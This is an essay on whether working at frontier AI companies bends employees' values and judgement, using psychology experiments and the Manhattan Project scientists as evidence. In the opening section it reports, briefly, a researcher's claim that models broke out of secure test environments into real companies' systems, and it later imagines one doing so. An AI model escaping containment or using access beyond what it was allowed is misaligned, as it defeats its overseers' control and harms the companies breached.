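# Does working towards artificial general intelligence undermine people's values and judgement?

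## What it would mean for the work to change people's values or judgement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it. DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010 and now owned by Google, was one of the first to say so. OpenAI announced the same goal in 2015, along with a pledge about safety. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Meta made AGI its top priority in January 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Companies like these, which train the most capable models of the day, are called frontier AI companies.

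Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes checking for them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree about even the year it arrived. The lack of a fixed definition matters for integrity because if a company promises to behave in a certain way once AGI is near, the person who judges whether it is near usually works for the company.

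Many of the builders also think the technology could end in catastrophe. Their main fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The prospect of superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, increases that fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported what two senior Anthropic researchers wrote publicly that September. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He pointed to models that had recently broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems. He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible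 competitors would develop the technology first.

The second of those reasons may well be true, but it is also convenient to believe for anyone whose salary, shares, reputation and friends all come from the work. Some people therefore suspect that the job slowly changes those who do it. Others reply that a sense of mission keeps employees honest where an ordinary job would not.

### Four claims

Suppose a researcher joins an AI company in 2023 and tells her friends that she will resign if it releases a model that outsiders have not tested. In 2026 the company releases one, and she stays. Her friends say that working there has changed her, which could mean several things.

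Value erosion is a change in what a person cares about or will do that their earlier self would reject and that good reasons did not produce. Both conditions are necessary. Someone who drops a cause after finding out that it does no good has not undergone value erosion, even if the change would have upset them five years earlier, because they had a good reason for it.

Or she may care as much as ever but now believe that outside testing achieves little. If she believes this because it makes staying comfortable, her reasoning is motivated, meaning that the conclusion she wants steers her thinking, usually without her noticing. Over many predictions, this habit should damage her calibration, the match between how confident she says she is and how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen, and forecasting researchers have ways to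 score this. Her judgement on a one-off question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, can't be checked this way until it is too late to be useful.

Perhaps neither her values nor her beliefs have changed, and she has gone quiet because speaking up would harm her. Epistemic integrity means forming beliefs from the evidence and stating them honestly even at personal risk, and she would be failing only at the second. This calls for a different remedy. Releasing her from a contract that forbids criticism might quickly restore her candour, but it would not correct a belief she had talked herself into.

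The remaining claim is about the company's staff as a whole. They may be more relaxed about untested releases in 2026 than in 2023 because people who objected to them resigned and the company hired others who never minded. This is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joins or leaves a group, without anyone changing.

In practice the four mix. If worried employees keep quiet, new colleagues hear one side of the argument and form their beliefs accordingly.

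### How easily values move

Values can shift with experience, even when little money is involved. The political scientist Yotam Margalit and the economist Moses Shayo describe an experiment they ran in VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. They recruited 2,700 adults in England and gave 1,560 of them, picked at random, £50 to invest over six weeks. Those who invested moved to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in economic success. Among people who traded real company shares with real money, the shift was 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The experimenters detected no effect among people who traded with pretend money, and the effect of assets that tracked American sports teams was small and statistically insignificant. Most of the shift was still there a year later.

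Chance decided who got the money, so selection cannot explain the result. It is harder to say whether the change in views counts as erosion. The index mixes beliefs with values, because how far luck decides who gets rich is a question of fact. The investors also became more confident that ordinary people can do well in the market, which they might reasonably have learned. But how well someone's own investments performed made little difference to how far their views moved, which is odd if they were learning from results.

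Studies of people who choose a new occupation, however, suggest that they tend to hold its typical values from the start. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues gave a standard values questionnaire to 39 English police trainees in their second week and again nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers and made arrests. In week two, the trainees already valued conformity and power more, and independence less, than Britons of the same age. None of these values had changed significantly nine months later. Psychology and business students showed the same pattern over two years. The business students cared more about power and less about other people's welfare from the start, as did sixth-formers eight to eleven months before they began the course. Value change was clearer among Polish migrants to Britain,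 whose daily lives had changed in nearly every way at once.

Thirty-nine trainees are too few to reveal a small shift, and a questionnaire about guiding principles may miss a change in what someone will put up with at work. Still, the contrast with the migrants is suggestive. AI jobs probably differ a good deal in how much of a person's life they change. An engineer who keeps her old flat and friends resembles the police trainees, while one who moves to San Francisco, lives with colleagues and marries one is closer to the migrants.

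### Who joins and who leaves

The cleanest way to detect selection is to measure people before they enter the industry. Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*, did this with 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt. In 2013 the students played a trust game, in which one player could send up to €8 to another, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the second player decided how much to send back. More than six years later the researchers traced 86% of the students. As students, those whose first permanent job was in finance had sent back about 30% less than those who went elsewhere. Even among the third of students most interested in finance, those who got in had returned half as much as those who did not. The bankers were already less trustworthy as undergraduates, but someone who surveyed them only in 2020 could easily have concluded that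 banking had made them so.

The people who leave a company can affect its average opinion as much as the people who join. In an invented example, an AI company hires 100 people, of whom 40 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 60 put it at 5%. The average is (40 × 30 + 60 × 5) / 100 = 15%. Over the next few years, 20 of the more worried group leave, along with 6 of the others, and the average falls to (20 × 30 + 54 × 5) / 74, or about 12%. Staff surveys taken before and after would show concern falling by about a fifth, although nobody changed their mind. If the company then fills the 26 vacancies with people who say 5%, the average drops to 10%. The 26 people who left average about 24%, so a journalist who interviews only former employees will overestimate how worried the company's staff were.

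Selection and real change can also occur together, so finding one does not rule out the other. Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which people who joined the military were already less agreeable than others and became even less agreeable after joining.

### Learning or distortion

If the researcher's beliefs did change, she may have been right to change them. People inside an AI company see unreleased models and test results that outsiders do not, and some worries, like some reassurances, turn out to be wrong once one knows the details. Inside knowledge does not always reassure people, either. Marks also wrote, as Nolan reported, that more senior employees are more concerned, which is the opposite of what one would expect if years of pay and promotion simply made people complacent. But selection could also explain this pattern, if the early recruits joined because they were worried.

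Philosophers have asked when a person should trust the views she expects to hold later. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, Reflection, on which she should treat her future self as an expert. If she supposes that her later confidence in A will be r, her confidence in A today, on that supposition, should also be r, or in symbols, Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases where following this principle would be a mistake. Someone who knows she is about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly should not now become 99% sure that she can fly. In a subtler case, an agnostic considers enrolling at the invented "William James University", where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that the atmosphere there would produce a belief in God, but that expectation is not evidence that God exists.

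Under Briggs's repair, a person should defer to her future self if she is certain that she will receive true evidence and respond to it rationally, and should come close to deferring if she is nearly certain. Someone about to join an AI company who expects to find its outlook more convincing in a year can therefore ask what she expects to convince her. She has reason to lean that way already if she expects it to be experimental results, but not if she expects it to be a year of socialising with people who share the outlook.

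An outsider trying to judge her from her reactions has a harder job. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows that, in a natural model of belief, anyone whose wishes bend their conclusions will hold the same beliefs, whatever the evidence, as some honest reasoner with a different starting point. Suppose one engineer's honest odds of catastrophe would be 1 to 4, but her wish for lower odds halves them to 1 to 8. Her colleague has no such wish and starts at 1 to 8. A reassuring test result that halves the odds takes both of them to 1 to 16. An alarming one that multiplies the odds by four would instead have taken both to 1 to 2. No series of test results can make their odds differ. An outsider therefore can't use someone's changes of mind to show that wishes have bent their conclusions, or to rule it out.

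Experimenters have found ways round this by controlling what people learn and when. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) first asked people for a median guess on a politically charged factual question, a number they thought the truth was as likely to exceed as to fall below. A source then told them either that their guess was too low or that it was too high. Since they had considered the two equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to trust the source more or less. They still trusted messages more when these suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

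Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly varied which party's endorsement of a ballot measure people saw and when they saw it. The order in which facts arrive should not affect an honest reasoner's conclusion. It can affect the conclusion if one piece of information, such as which party backs a proposal, creates a wish that biases how the person interprets later information. The test can't detect a wish that shifts every estimate by the same factor, like the engineer's, because the order then makes no difference.

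### What to ask about each case

Nobody can randomise when an AI researcher meets an argument and when she receives her shares. The nearest substitute is a dated record of her beliefs, especially those she held beforehand. Such a record is much stronger evidence than her recollection years later. If the engineer wrote down 1 to 4 before the job offer and 1 to 8 a week after accepting it, and learned nothing about AI in between, the wish becomes the most likely explanation for the change.

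It also matters what a person who changed her mind stood to gain, including status and friendship as well as money. A change of mind is better evidence of learning when it goes against her interests than when it serves them. Her conduct is also more informative when acting on her stated view required a sacrifice. Giving up shares or a job shows that a belief is sincere, but not that it is correct, since people have made large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

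Finally, the answer depends on the comparison group. For the company with 100 hires, comparing this year's staff with the original intake would give the wrong answer. Comparing each remaining employee's estimate with the one they gave on arrival would show that nobody had changed their mind, and tracing the 26 who left would show that they were the more worried employees.

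## The atomic bomb scientists and the end of their reason for building it

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. At its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people under an army general, Leslie Groves. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory in the closed town of Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the weapon was designed. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that it would not, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Almost all of the scientists kept working on the bomb. Because their reason for joining ended at a known time, we can examine what they did afterwards.

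### The race with Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that it might make a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, feared that German research would lead to a Nazi weapon. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Department of Energy history, he raised the matter in November 1939 with James Chadwick, who led the Liverpool physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on America the following year. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew as much as the Americans did. This assumption was prudent in wartime, but it also helped him argue for the bigger programme he wanted.

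The fear of a German bomb weakened in stages. By the end of 1943 British intelligence officers had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, though Groves would not accept this as final. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was telling them that it had been in one. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured laboratories in Europe, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, which came the next spring.

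It is unclear how much of this reached the scientists. Groves tried to limit the news so that they would keep working, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris under Alex Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). In Chicago, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the European war. Anyone who shared that fear still had their original reason for building the bomb until 8 May 1945. They then had less than ten weeks before the first bomb test, on 16 July, which is not long to reconsider two or three years' work.

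The officials in charge had never been thinking only of Germany. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 committee meeting on where to use the first bomb. The committee generally favoured a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because a bomb that failed to explode would sink in deep water. In March 1945 Groves and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but would not remove the need to go ahead. Groves added that holding back would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. Rotblat, by contrast, told Makhijani that the scientists never had any idea the bomb would be used against Japan. If he was right, many of them were working for an organisation whose purpose had always been wider than their own.

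### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. That March, he later wrote, Groves remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. At the end of the year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file alleging that he was a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

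*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", reports the reasons his colleagues gave him, before and after he left, for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. Those who gave it wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others accepted that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and put off their campaigning until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

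Historians have since complicated his story. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and in December 1944 a diplomatic row broke out over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see their old boss, a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing the non-Britons from his team. Rotblat himself had warned that his account left out personal elements that were not unimportant. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that his papers are inconsistent with parts of what he wrote. For example, he said that a box containing all his documents vanished on the way home, yet an archive now holds many of his papers from Los Alamos.

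Rotblat's timing is also awkward because, as Norris points out, he stayed for eight months after the remark that shocked him. In reply, another reader quoted a 1998 interview in which Rotblat said he had realized soon after arriving that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb in time. He had kept working, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut, and left only after a definite report that they had stopped. Leaving was also easier for him than for many of his colleagues because he had somewhere to return to. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics of having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Brown still calls the departure "no less noble" for being more complicated than Rotblat's version.

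So the one man's departure is poor evidence that he had stronger values than those who stayed. He didn't claim to be a different kind of person, either, and forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Why the others carried on

Robert Wilson, the youngest group leader at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war. In the documentary *Day After Trinity* (transcribed by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated. He could not understand why he hadn't, given everything he believed before, during and after the war. But he said the idea "simply was not in the air", and he knew of no one who had suggested leaving or had left at the time.

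Rotblat had worked in Wilson's group. Wilson was speaking of May 1945, several months after Rotblat left, so he may not have had that departure in mind. The security officers had also made sure that nobody heard Rotblat's reason for leaving. His colleagues thought he was going home because he was worried about his wife, which gave them no cause to ask whether they should stay. If he had been free to explain himself, others might have considered leaving too.

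Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and Robert's younger brother, recalled in the same film that most of the fervour for the bomb had been anti-fascist and directed against Germany, yet nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He said this was because the machinery had caught them and they were anxious to make the bomb work, not because they understood its significance for the war with Japan. The laboratory had moved to a six-day week shortly after American intelligence learned that the German bomb effort had failed. Wilson remembered working almost every night until he nearly dropped. Byers reports that Richard Feynman, then one of the younger physicists, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

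All these accounts are decades-old memories of men who knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and they may understate how much the men questioned the work at the time. Wilson did question it in early 1945, when he put up notices for a meeting on the "impact of the gadget", meaning the bomb. He described the meeting in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held the meeting anyway, and Oppenheimer came and dominated it. About 20 people attended, or between 30 and 50 by Wilson's account in the film. They asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

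Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If the bomb was still secret, they would be planning the peace without knowing that atomic weapons were possible. The scientists suspected that the army would keep the weapon secret if it could, and they agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it. In 1982 Wilson called this reasoning a "rationalization".

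The argument had some merit, since a peace settlement that ignored atomic weapons might well have been worse. But the people making it would otherwise have had to consider stopping, and it gave them a reason to continue the same work faster. It also set a deadline, the San Francisco conference, which opened on 25 April and finished in June. The first test was not until 16 July. If the conference had been their real reason for continuing, missing it should have led them to reconsider, but preparations for the test went on. Wilson does seem to have believed the part about a demonstration. He later said that he felt betrayed when the bomb fell on Japan without discussion or a peaceful demonstration, in a passage quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019).

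Robert Oppenheimer made his best-known remark about this kind of momentum in 1954, at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. He was explaining how his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. In 1949 he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build it, but in 1951 a much better design appeared. He testified that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. That fits what Rotblat's colleagues told him about curiosity, but Oppenheimer was speaking from memory nine years later, under hostile questioning, and his testimony is not a record of what anyone at Los Alamos thought in 1945.

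### Protest from Chicago

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main problems, and work there had slowed. Its scientists began to talk about what would happen after the war. Byers describes how they organised seminars even though the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

In June a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report. They argued that the bomb could not stay secret, that other countries would need perhaps three or four years to overcome the American lead, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such control needed, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, close to their forecast. Three years of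 work on the bomb had evidently not stopped these seven from seeing clearly what it would lead to.

The Franck Report had little effect on the decision to use the bomb. Franck took it to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would save, although the report discusses them. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

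Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, then tried a petition. His first version asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war and drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to a note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. In a covering letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other sites, Szilard compared scientists who kept silent with Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes. To win more support, he softened the text to allow an attack if Japan had first refused detailed surrender terms. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the softened version, had 69 co-signers. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. Groves held the petition back until August, an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret, and President Truman never saw it.

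Compton also asked for a poll. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the participating sections. Each voter wrote an option's number on a slip and put it in an envelope.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the militarily most effective way to bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
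| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold it from military use but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on both sides could quote these figures. Of the 150 voters, 131 (87%) chose an option that eventually allowed full military use, and 127 (85%) chose something other than the option that put military effectiveness first. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also the vaguest, since it could mean anything from an explosion over an empty bay to the destruction of a naval base. Still, most of these scientists wanted Japan to have a warning and another chance to surrender,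 and only 19 would have ruled out military use in that war. The ballot had no question about whether they should stop work.

The protests had more effect after the war. Members of Franck's committee formed the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that warned the public about nuclear weapons. *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)*, from Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered, records that Wilson refused any job that needed a security clearance and helped to organise two associations of atomic scientists. The movement did not achieve its main aim, international control. Rotblat turned to medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, starting in 1957. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The conferences get some of the credit for the 1963 treaty that banned most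 nuclear tests.

### What staying shows

Many of these scientists spent the following years campaigning against nuclear weapons, which would be hard to explain if the work had permanently eroded their values. Selection can't account for it, because hardly anyone had left the project and the campaigners were largely the people who had built the bomb.

A temporary change is more plausible. Wilson went from pacifism to what he called a patriotic fever, in which he would have done anything necessary to get on with the war, and returned to pacifism afterwards. He had a good reason to abandon pacifism at first, because he thought a Nazi victory might bring a thousand years of dark ages. He could not later explain why he carried on after that danger had passed. By his own account, his beliefs stayed the same throughout, but he failed to apply them. This differs from value erosion and from talking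 oneself into a convenient belief. He was too busy to ask whether he should continue, and nobody around him was asking either. Although the lapse was temporary, that did not reduce the harm to the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Other scientists had a credible new reason to stay, which was to prevent deaths in the war against Japan. American troops were still fighting on Okinawa in June 1945, an invasion of Japan's main islands was due to begin on 1 November, and commanders expected enormous losses. A physicist who stayed for this reason was not necessarily deceiving himself. A US government survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by the planned invasion date even without the bombs, but historians still dispute this, and nobody at Los Alamos could have known it at the time. Telling this reason from an excuse would require dated records of who was already talking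 about Japan before Germany stopped being a threat. No such records exist for most of the staff, so it is impossible to say how many held the reason all along.

The difference between the two laboratories suggests that momentum is a large part of the explanation. Scientists at both sites had worked on the same weapon and feared the same enemy, but open dissent was much stronger at Chicago, where the work had slackened, than at Los Alamos. The comparison is rough because Chicago had Szilard, who would probably have organised a petition anywhere, while the director of Los Alamos steered its one big discussion towards finishing the job. Their influence also suggests that a few people can decide whether a group questions its work at all.

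### Where AI companies differ

Staff at AI companies work under much looser restrictions than the atomic scientists did. The army censored letters from Los Alamos, the Franck Report carried a warning about the Espionage Act, and Rotblat could not even tell his friends why he was leaving. The Anthropic researchers Hubinger and Marks wrote publicly about catastrophic risk while still employed there. Secrecy is therefore a weaker excuse for AI staff who stay without asking whether they should.

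The state also owned the bomb and decided how to use it. The Chicago scientists could only send advice up a chain of command whose members disagreed with them. If one of them had resigned, the army would have lost one physicist, and because the reason would have stayed secret, no one would have faced public pressure. An AI researcher who resigns can tell a newspaper why, or go to work for a competitor.

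Los Alamos shows that curiosity, long hours, good company and fear for one's career can keep people at work without equity, so paying AI staff entirely in cash would not remove the problem. The case can't show how equity affects people's judgement, because nobody there held shares that would rise in value if the test succeeded.

The scientists' reason for building the bomb, that the Nazis might get it first, clearly stopped being true when Germany surrendered. Some AI companies say that a less careful rival would build AGI first if they didn't, but they have several rivals, and new ones can appear. The companies' staff may never see a day when that reason clearly stops being true, so anyone who wants to know when to reconsider would have to choose the conditions in advance.

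## Experiments on how assigned roles and pay bend judgement

Historians can't tell how much of the Los Alamos scientists' thinking came from the work and how much they brought with them. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem in the laboratory by randomly assigning people a side to take or a way to earn money, which rules out selection. Most of these experiments are short and involve small sums, so they are better at showing that a role can bias someone than at showing how large the bias would be after five years in a job.

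### Wanting a conclusion and finding reasons for it

The psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) became the standard account of how wishes affect beliefs. People who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish biases which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind as they build the case. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion.

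Some of the evidence comes from experiments on how people see themselves. Kunda and two colleagues led some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion was an advantage, and others that introversion was. Both types rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage. But the extraverts always rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, because people's memories limited what they could believe about themselves. In a related experiment, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall acting like introverts and slower to recall acting like extraverts.

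Critics in the 1970s had made an objection much like Little's. They argued that any apparently self-serving belief could come from a person's earlier beliefs, with no wish involved. Random assignment and a measurable change in the speed of recall make that argument harder to maintain.

On this account, an engineer who wants to think that a new model is safe to release will more easily remember the tests it passed than the ones it failed. If the model has just broken into another company's systems, she will struggle to argue that it is safe. She can reach the conclusion she wants more easily when the question is vague. Kunda cites work showing that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait when they can define it themselves than when the experimenter defines it. People can also choose their own definitions of "safe enough" and "close to AGI".

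Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily remove the bias. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and judged them more favourably, but the extra attention did not explain why they liked the person more. An AI company's employees may likewise know its models better than any outsider and still judge them too kindly.

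Wanting to be right improves judgement in some conditions. People who were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but telling them afterwards made no difference. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help when people have no better method available. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their judgements did worse because they gave more weight to irrelevant details.

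### The accident case

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge as fair or true what benefits oneself. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which experimenters told people that one worker was paid $25 for seven hours and asked what another, who had worked ten hours, should get. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined that the other person had worked them said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give $35.71, and paying both workers the same total would give $25. Both principles are respectable, so each group could give a good reason for an answer that suited it.

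Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues then studied the bias in a legal dispute. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the procedure. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement, and guessed how much a real judge who had read the same pages had awarded. They earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award.

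They then had 30 minutes to settle. The driver started with $10 in real money, and each $10,000 in the settlement cost him $1 of it. Every five minutes both sides submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side lost $5,000 (50 cents) in legal fees. If a pair never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side had spent $25,000 on fees. Both sides would therefore have been better off settling near the judge's figure at the start.

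In early versions, the motorcyclists' guesses of the judge's award averaged almost twice the drivers', and pairs whose guesses were far apart were the least likely to settle. That pattern alone doesn't show that biased reading caused the failures to settle, because stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to compromise.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) therefore varied only when people learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the testimony. The rest learned them after reading it and making their guesses, just before the bargaining began. Everyone knew their role while bargaining, so everyone had the same reasons to bluff or hold out. But only those who knew from the start could read the testimony with a side in mind, and they more often failed to settle. Little and Nunnari's experiment on party endorsements uses the same logic.

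Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Participants who learned their role early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. When they compared how well rival hypotheses fitted the new data, the hypothesis of no effect did best. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success and attributed the smaller effect to the tightly controlled setting, which seems generous. They also found that the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of the difference in settlement. Kunda's account would predict this, but the finding is risky to rely on because it explains an effect that may not exist.

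The doubt is mainly about whether biased reading makes bargaining fail. It bears less on whether people on opposite sides predict the judge's decision differently, and that question is more relevant to the judgement of AI researchers.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Babcock and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, using the accident case with 98 business students at the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania. The students earned points towards their course grade instead of money, and all knew their roles before reading the case. After the reading, the researchers gave half of them a note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. They asked these students to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

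| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Motorcyclist's guess of the award minus the driver's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of five-minute rounds to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages represent nine pairs and one pair. The remaining gap of $4,676 has a standard error of about $6,100, so the true figure could be zero or as much as $17,000. The list clearly reduced the bias, but the data don't support Babcock and colleagues' claim that it removed the bias. They also acknowledge that the note may have hinted at what they hoped to see.

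A warning without the list does not seem to work. In earlier research, the team told people about the bias and found no change in their guesses or in how often they settled. These people expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. On Kunda's account, the list may work better because writing it makes a person look for facts that favour the other side, while a warning leaves her with the same one-sided set in mind.

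Before reading a new model's test results, a safety researcher could likewise write down the best reasons to think her employer's plan will fail. She may find this harder than the students did, because the weaknesses in their cases were all somewhere in the 27 pages, whereas a researcher whose friends and colleagues mostly agree with her may never have heard the strongest objections.

### Auditors and hired agents

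Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them and can replace them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for how such a conflict of interest can compromise professionals, who often don't realise how compromised they are.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outsider thinking of investing in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards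 the company that had hired them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Over five cases, the gap in approvals comes to less than half a case per auditor. But the auditors had no real client, and they had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Age and years of experience made no difference to the answers. Working out the right treatment themselves before judging the company's version didn't help the auditors either.

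A company's auditor has a client relationship and a financial interest, so the team ran two more experiments to separate their effects. Each used 112 people, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents advised their clients on the price, then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's true value. Agents had nothing to gain from favouring their clients in this estimate, and they earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

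The agents' private estimates were still biased. In the first experiment, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of $7.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected their estimates but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which would explain only about $1 million of the gap. In the second experiment, the gap was $5.2 million, and the effects the agents reported would explain less than $1.8 million of it. Of the agents in that experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were that close.

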